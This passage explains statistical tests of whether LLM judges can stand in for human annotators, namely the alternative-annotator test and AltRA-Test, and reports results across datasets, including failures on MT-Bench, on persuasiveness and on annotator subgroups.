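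Suppose that on 100 examples the judge agrees better on 15, the annotator on 20, and they do equally well on 65. Counting ties for both, the judge is at least as good on 80% of examples and the annotator on 85%. Because a judge is cheaper, the test allows it a deficit, ε, which Calderon and colleagues set at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The judge counts as beating the annotator if its deficit is significantly smaller than ε. Here the deficit is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.06. That is significantly below 0.2 but not 0.1, so the judge would beat an expert but not a crowd worker. It may replace the annotators if it beats at least half of them, after a correction for multiple comparisons.

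On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six language models passed with some form of instructions. The exception was MT-Bench, where experts choose between chatbot answers. GPT-4o came closest, but no version of it beat half the experts. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that GPT-4 agreed with MT-Bench's experts slightly more often than they agreed with each other. The newer test requires statistical confidence, which is harder to reach when each expert has judged only about 82 examples.

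The test requires the same people to judge many examples, which rules out most crowdsourced votes. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human verdicts on each example, replaces one at random with the judge's, and measures how much the panel's agreement changes. The judge passes if, with 95% confidence, disagreement rises by less than a tenth. About 100 examples are often enough, but each needs at least three human verdicts and an Arena comparison has only one, so a developer would have to collect about 300 new verdicts.

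Of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, 35% passed with standard instructions and 47% with the best instructions for each judge. The task mattered more than the judge. Every judge passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness. When humans chose between chatbot answers in one dataset, agreement among them, corrected for chance, was 0.28. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, while adding GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24.

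A judge that passes with a mixed group of annotators may still fail to represent some of them. On a dataset about conversation safety, four judges passed overall, but three of them failed when Omar and colleagues used only the verdicts of Latinx annotators. The test also can't detect mistakes that judges and people share.
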